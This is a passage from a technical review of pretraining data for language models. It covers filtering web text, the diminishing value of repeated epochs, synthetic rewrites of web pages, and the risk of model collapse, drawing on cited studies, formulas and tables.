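where C is the training compute in FLOP. Since the models didn't repeat text, a shortage can't explain the trend. Larger models seem to learn more from varied, messy text than small ones do.

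Under this formula, Epoch AI's assumption that 10–40% of deduplicated web text is usable corresponds to training runs of about 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. All the models in the earlier table of disclosed datasets used more compute than that. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute, but Mizrahi and colleagues warn that a different curve might fit better at such scales. Nemotron-CC had also already been through deduplication and some cleaning, so keeping all of it does not mean keeping all the raw web text. The formula applies to compute-optimal training. When the team trained a model of fixed size on increasing amounts of text, the best share to keep rose much more slowly. This matters because most developers train their models on more text than is compute-optimal.

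*DataComp-LM* found that the filters that did best with small models also tended to do best with a model of 7 billion parameters. In these tests, though, the pool always held about 57 times as many tokens as the training run needed, so even a filter that kept only 2% left enough text. At that ratio, the whole 240-trillion-token pool would be enough for a run of 4.2 trillion tokens, while developers now use 15 to 36 trillion.

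A developer who runs short of filtered text can repeat it instead of loosening the filter. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten epochs of text filtered to DCLM-Baseline's standard with one epoch of the RefinedWeb-style set it came from, which was ten times larger, so both runs used the same number of tokens. The repeated text gave better benchmark scores at every compute budget they tried, if they increased weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, ten epochs scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with double that, while a single epoch of fresh DCLM-Baseline text scored 0.550.

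Models trained on more tokens per parameter tolerated more repetition, so repeating strictly filtered text suits developers who overtrain their models. But Fang and colleagues compared this only with using more loosely filtered text once. They expect that if data were much scarcer than compute, repeating the looser set a couple of times would work better than repeating the strict set many times.

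### Training on unfiltered text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied that case. They asked which dataset gives the best model if compute is no constraint, so that a developer can use any model size and any number of epochs. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's pool and applied five filters to it:

| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
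| Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Pages without much internal repetition | 45.3% |
| English pages | 28.2% |
| All of RefinedWeb's rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% |

They trained models of different sizes on each version for up to 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs of the full sample, and measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner English text. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text predicted worse than those trained on the output of the first four filters, however long it trained. At 330 million parameters and above, training on unfiltered text eventually gave better predictions than training on the output of any of the five filters, and larger models reached that point sooner. This happened even though most of the unfiltered text failed the English filter and the test text was English. DCLM-Baseline's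 2.1% amounted to only 14 million tokens, so they repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and unfiltered text still gave better predictions.

They then added two kinds of junk to the sample: random strings of letters, and extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both made the smallest model worse, but the harm shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, most mixtures containing shuffled pages gave better results than the original sample after about 11 billion tokens of training. A shuffled page about France still has "France" near "Paris", so a model can learn something from it.

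Mohri and colleagues explain the importance of size with a simplified linear model that has to learn several unrelated patterns, some useful and some junk. Its rank, r, limits how many it can store. If there are ρ patterns with strengths σ₁ to σ_ρ, from strongest to weakest, the lowest error it can reach above unavoidable noise is:

excess error = the sum of σⱼ² for j = r + 1 to ρ

When r is small, strong junk patterns can displace useful ones. Once r reaches ρ, the excess error is zero, so the junk does no harm.

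Greater capacity would not help with fluent but false text, however. A model of any size can't learn the right capital of France from pages that consistently name the wrong one. A search of the pool for pages related to four MMLU subjects found few that contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, for example, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it.

To see whether the main result would hold for larger pools, the researchers compared unfiltered text with the RefinedWeb version in samples of up to 10 billion tokens. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on the filtered version after about one epoch with the 670-million-token sample, three epochs with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. At 80 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text never caught up with the largest sample. Extending these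 trends to all 240 trillion tokens suggests that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

They reached that figure under two separate assumptions, 600 training tokens per parameter and four epochs. The first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for about 42 epochs, and the second implies one with about 170 trillion parameters. The two estimates therefore agree on compute but differ tenfold in model size, and both extend the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any the team tested. They made no such projection for DCLM-Baseline, the strictest filter.

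The small samples contained few duplicates, but the full pool contains many. All the models used every parameter on every token, unlike most of those in the earlier table. The team didn't test whether the advantage remains after post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

Strict filtering still looks better with the compute most developers have. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) filtered 496 million German web pages down to the 5% that were coherent, informative and educational, which left 28 billion tokens. Training on this set for 3.6 epochs gave average benchmark scores 4.9 points higher than a single pass over 100 billion tokens of randomly chosen pages. The lead was 5.1 points for a 1-billion-parameter model, and strict filtering was still ahead in a smaller model after 7.2 epochs. Strictness alone wasn't enough,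 since another team's selection of 21 billion tokens did worse than random pages when used for 4.8 epochs.

The German result doesn't contradict the finding about unfiltered text. At the average page length in the random sample, the whole German collection would contain about 385 billion tokens, so even the longest run on random pages, at 200 billion tokens, was only about half a pass through it. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, unfiltered text gave better results only after a model with 1 billion parameters had trained on a far smaller pool ten times.

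## Repeating text and generating more of it

A developer whose filtered dataset is too small for a planned training run can train on it for several epochs, or have a model write more text based on it (synthetic text). Repetition needs no preparation, but each pass adds less than the one before. Synthetic text is worded differently, but much of its content is not new.

### What a repeated token is worth

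Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, to measure how quickly repeated text loses its value. They assumed that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction, δ, less than the previous pass. The first pass over U unique tokens is then worth U, the second (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. However many passes follow, the total never exceeds U + U·R*, where R* = (1 − δ)/δ. Replacing the sum with a smooth curve gives the amount of fresh text that would have the same value:

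D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The team fitted the formula to 182 training runs and got an R* of 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. For 1 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Equivalent fresh tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
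| No limit | 16.4 |

The first few repeats are therefore almost as good as new text. In a direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Epoch AI's multiplier of three to five covers these early repeats.

### When more epochs make a model worse

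Under the formula, extra epochs never make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues knew of runs where extra epochs did make the model worse, but left them out of the fit because the formula can't represent them. They expected that suitable regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training text) could prevent the problem.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested this with 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell and then rose as the number of epochs increased. Making the model bigger eventually raised the loss too. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs.

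Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it loss kept falling as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters. The second was to train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the team's estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

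The team expressed these gains as data efficiency, the factor by which the standard method would need more text to reach the same loss.

| Method | Best measured result | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay | 2.09× (one 1.4-billion-parameter model) | 2.29× |
| Weight decay and ensembles | 3.75× (five 1.4-billion-parameter models) | 5.17× |

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every prompt. But the team kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight by training a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text plus text the ensemble generated.

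Later work got more out of repeated text by changing how the model is trained. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens and varied the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates to its parameters. The lowest loss was 3.124 with batches of 512 sequences, reached after 8 epochs, and 2.977 with batches of 64, reached after 20. Cutting the documents into new sequences for every epoch and changing how the model stores its vocabulary together lowered the loss to 2.946, reached after 32 epochs.

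Small batches make training slow because the updates have to happen one after another, and extra chips can speed them up only so much. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result.

Other teams altered the text so that the model never trains on exactly the same problem twice. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random tokens in a second copy of each passage and trained on both copies. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens, and its loss was lowest at epoch 16 and then rose. Together, replacing some tokens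 with random ones, reversing some passages and sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.805.

These experiments are much smaller than real training runs. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the 200 million that Kim and colleagues mostly used, although their gains held in tests with up to 1.6 billion. They also used far less text relative to model size. Their 300-million-parameter model had less than one unique token per parameter, whereas Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter. A developer with 100 trillion unique tokens would need a model with 150 trillion parameters to have as little text per parameter as they did.

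### How much large models gain from repetition

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, covered a range of ratios closer to current practice. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, for 1 to 16 epochs, and compared each with models of the same size trained once on fresh text. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 87–102% as much as fresh ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after this many epochs:

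E = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. In the measurements, the average value fell to half at four to five epochs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs with 300. In the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, it doesn't fall to half until about 25 epochs. The gap may be partly due to the runs they left out. Chai and Xiong could compare some repeated runs with a single epoch on the same text, and about a quarter of those repeated runs ended up worse.

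Model size made little difference to E at a given ratio of tokens to parameters. But with a fixed dataset, a larger model has less text per parameter, so it tolerates less repetition. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. For the same number of repeats, loss was higher when each part of the dataset was repeated several times in a row or when the repeats were concentrated in a few documents.

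Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept the form of the 2023 formula but let R* vary with the size of the model and the amount of unique text:

R* = 56,000 × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

In this version, repeated text loses value faster in larger models and in models trained on more text per parameter. To see how much the three estimates differ, suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model for ten epochs on 1.5 trillion unique tokens, for a total of 15 trillion, the same as Llama 3.

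| Formula | Largest model used in the fit (billions of parameters) | Value of the ten epochs (trillions of fresh tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| Chai and Xiong | 0.36 | about 8 |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The lowest figure comes from the weakest method. Qin and colleagues estimated the value of repeated tokens from a curve fitted to all their single-epoch runs. Where such a curve is nearly flat, a small error in loss becomes a large error in the estimated number of tokens. When Chai and Xiong tried the same method on their own runs, they found no consistent trend as tokens per parameter increased, although their direct measurements showed the value rising. But all three formulas must be extrapolated far beyond the models they were based on, and the fivefold spread in their estimates reflects how little has been published about heavy repetition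 in large models.

### Rewriting web pages

Most synthetic text for pretraining is made by having a model rewrite existing pages, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. Su and colleagues used a model with 12 billion parameters to make the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC. They had it clean up 403 billion tokens of text from low-quality pages and restate 451 billion tokens from high-quality pages in several ways.

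| Source | Form of the new text | Tokens produced (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor pages | Encyclopedia style | 336 |
| Good pages | Encyclopedia style | 373 |
| Good pages | Questions and answers | 500 |
| Good pages | Extracted knowledge | 304 |
| Good pages | Lists of facts | 203 |
| Good pages | Condensed passages | 158 |

The good pages yielded 3.4 new tokens for each original one. The team split long pages into segments before rewriting them, because the model tended to drop detail when it rewrote a lot of text at once.

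They also made a smaller dataset from the best 0.6 trillion human-written tokens and 0.5 trillion tokens of questions and answers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 59.0% on MMLU, compared with 53.4% for DCLM-Baseline. Some of that gain came from the different filter, and some may have come from the question-and-answer format, since MMLU also consists of questions. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer text raised a 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 25% to 38% but barely changed its average over 22 tasks.

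Nguyen and colleagues focused mainly on pages that filters reject. They started with web text that had passed RefinedWeb's rules and asked Llama 3.3 70B to work out the purpose of each page and write a better version. A classifier then picked the best 10% of the new versions, which the team added to the best 10% of the original pages. About 82% of the added text came from pages that the filter would have discarded. The table gives average scores on the 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

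| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best rewritten pages | 27.0 | 31.7 | – |
| Both together | 29.9 | 37.5 | 44.5 |
| Best original pages from a pool twice as large | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

Adding rewritten pages helped more than doubling the supply of web text, and the benefit grew with model size. The 3-billion-parameter result came from a mix of 60% original and 40% rewritten text, and an equal split scored lower, at 36.4.

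The method takes a lot of compute. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter of the writing model. If the new versions were as long as the originals, producing them for the largest experiment took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or eight times the compute used to train the 7-billion-parameter model. A developer can reuse the text for many models, but only a tenth of it passes the classifier. Some of the improvement may also come from information the writing model learned in training, rather than from the rejected pages.

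Repeatedly rewriting the same pages also has diminishing returns. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) returned to their 200 million tokens and had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite every page 32 times. The resulting synthetic text, about 3.7 billion tokens, helped as much as 96 million more tokens of web text, so the average synthetic token was worth less than 3% of a fresh one. Further rewrites seemed unlikely to add much. The rewrites were equivalent to having 1.48 times the original data. This rose to 1.64 times when the team joined all versions of a page into one long document, and to 1.80 times when they instead inserted generated explanations between parts of the original page.

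Qin and colleagues predict that rewriting stops helping at about 7 billion parameters, the size at which Nguyen and colleagues measured their largest gain. The measured result deserves more weight because the prediction extends a trend from models with at most 600 million parameters, and the rewriting model had only 1.7 billion.

### How much synthetic text to include

The largest study of this question is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), who trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The best share of rewritten web pages in the training mix settled at around 30%. At the larger data budgets, a mix of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss with one-fifth to one-tenth as much training as ordinary text alone, while rewritten text alone was no better than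 ordinary text. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the ordinary text was unfiltered and a good filter would have removed some of the same clutter.

Kang and colleagues also had a model write textbook chapters from keywords and outlines rather than from existing pages. Training data made up of one-third such chapters gave better results than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but data with two-thirds gave worse results. Using a model with more than about 8 billion parameters to write the text didn't make it more useful.

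How the best share of synthetic text changes with model size is less clear. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high share less well. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite from training runs at the scale of 1 trillion tokens, where the best share was about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter model. Because 25% was the largest share tested, the best share for the larger model could be higher.

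Developers already generate trillions of tokens of synthetic text for training. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. The company that prepared the mix generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages. If all of this synthetic text went into the mix once, it would make up about 40% of the mix.

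Some researchers have gone further and dropped web text altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) presents small models trained only on synthetic text based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles. One of them declined to answer questions about 67% of the people and things outside those articles, compared with 7% for a web-trained model. Declining is useful in a small model, but a general-purpose model needs knowledge from far more sources.

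In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) used part of the training compute on computer-generated patterns that aren't language, such as nested brackets, before moving on to ordinary text. At equal compute, repeating 100 million tokens of ordinary text gave better predictions than any of these patterns.

### Whether synthetic text loses rare content

The main worry about synthetic text is that errors build up when each new model learns from the output of the last. Shumailov and colleagues showed that such repeated training makes rare content disappear, an effect known as model collapse. Suppose a fact appears on one page in 10,000, and a model that matches this frequency exactly writes 10,000 pages. There is still a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, a second model trained only on those pages can't learn it, and neither can any later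 model in the chain.

That argument assumes that synthetic text replaces human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original text in the training data at every round largely prevents the damage, since the rare fact stays available. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a 300-million-parameter model write text for a new model of the same size, and the new model did better than the first when it trained on that text together with the original 200 million tokens.

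The type of synthetic text also matters. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rewritten web pages, but training mixes that included generated textbooks showed some of the patterns that the theory predicts. A rewritten page is based on a human original, while a textbook written from an outline depends more on the model's most probable outputs. Both studies covered a single round of generation, so they provide little evidence about what happens after many rounds.

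Synthetic text can also be repetitive without losing any particular fact. Kazdan and colleagues applied their test for near-duplicates in meaning to 44 million rewritten documents released with *Recycling the Web*. The documents began to grow closer in meaning faster than expected in samples about a tenth the size of those where this began in FineWeb-Edu. The researchers didn't train models on the collection to measure the effect. But if capable models treat texts with the same meaning as repeats, a trillion synthetic tokens will add less than a trillion human-written ones.
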